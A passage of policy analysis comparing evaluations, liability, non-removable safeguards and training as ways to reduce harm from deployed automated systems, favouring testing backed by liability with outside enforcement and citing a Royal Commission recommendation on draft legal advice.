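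Evaluations and liability each work well at one end of the range and poorly at the other. Splitting the money between them gives a steady result across the range if they cost the same and their effects are proportional to spending. The figures leave out any extra benefit from stopping deployers who would be stopped only by both measures together.

Safeguards that deployers can't remove are just as steady, but only because they are assumed to work almost equally well in every state. They deserve priority where developers can build reliable ones and few deployers have a good reason to switch them off. If deployers can remove them freely, they lose much of their advantage when accepted tradeoffs are common. Training prevents less harm than evaluations do in every state, so whatever the mix, it would be the better choice only if it were cheaper.

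Testing backed by liability therefore ranks well across the range. A law could treat failure to test as careless and require the deployer to decide before launch what error rate would make it stop. Somebody outside the project would need the power to enforce that limit, because many of the documented deployers carried on after a warning. The Royal Commission also recommended that officials either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, which would make it harder to leave unwelcome advice in draft.
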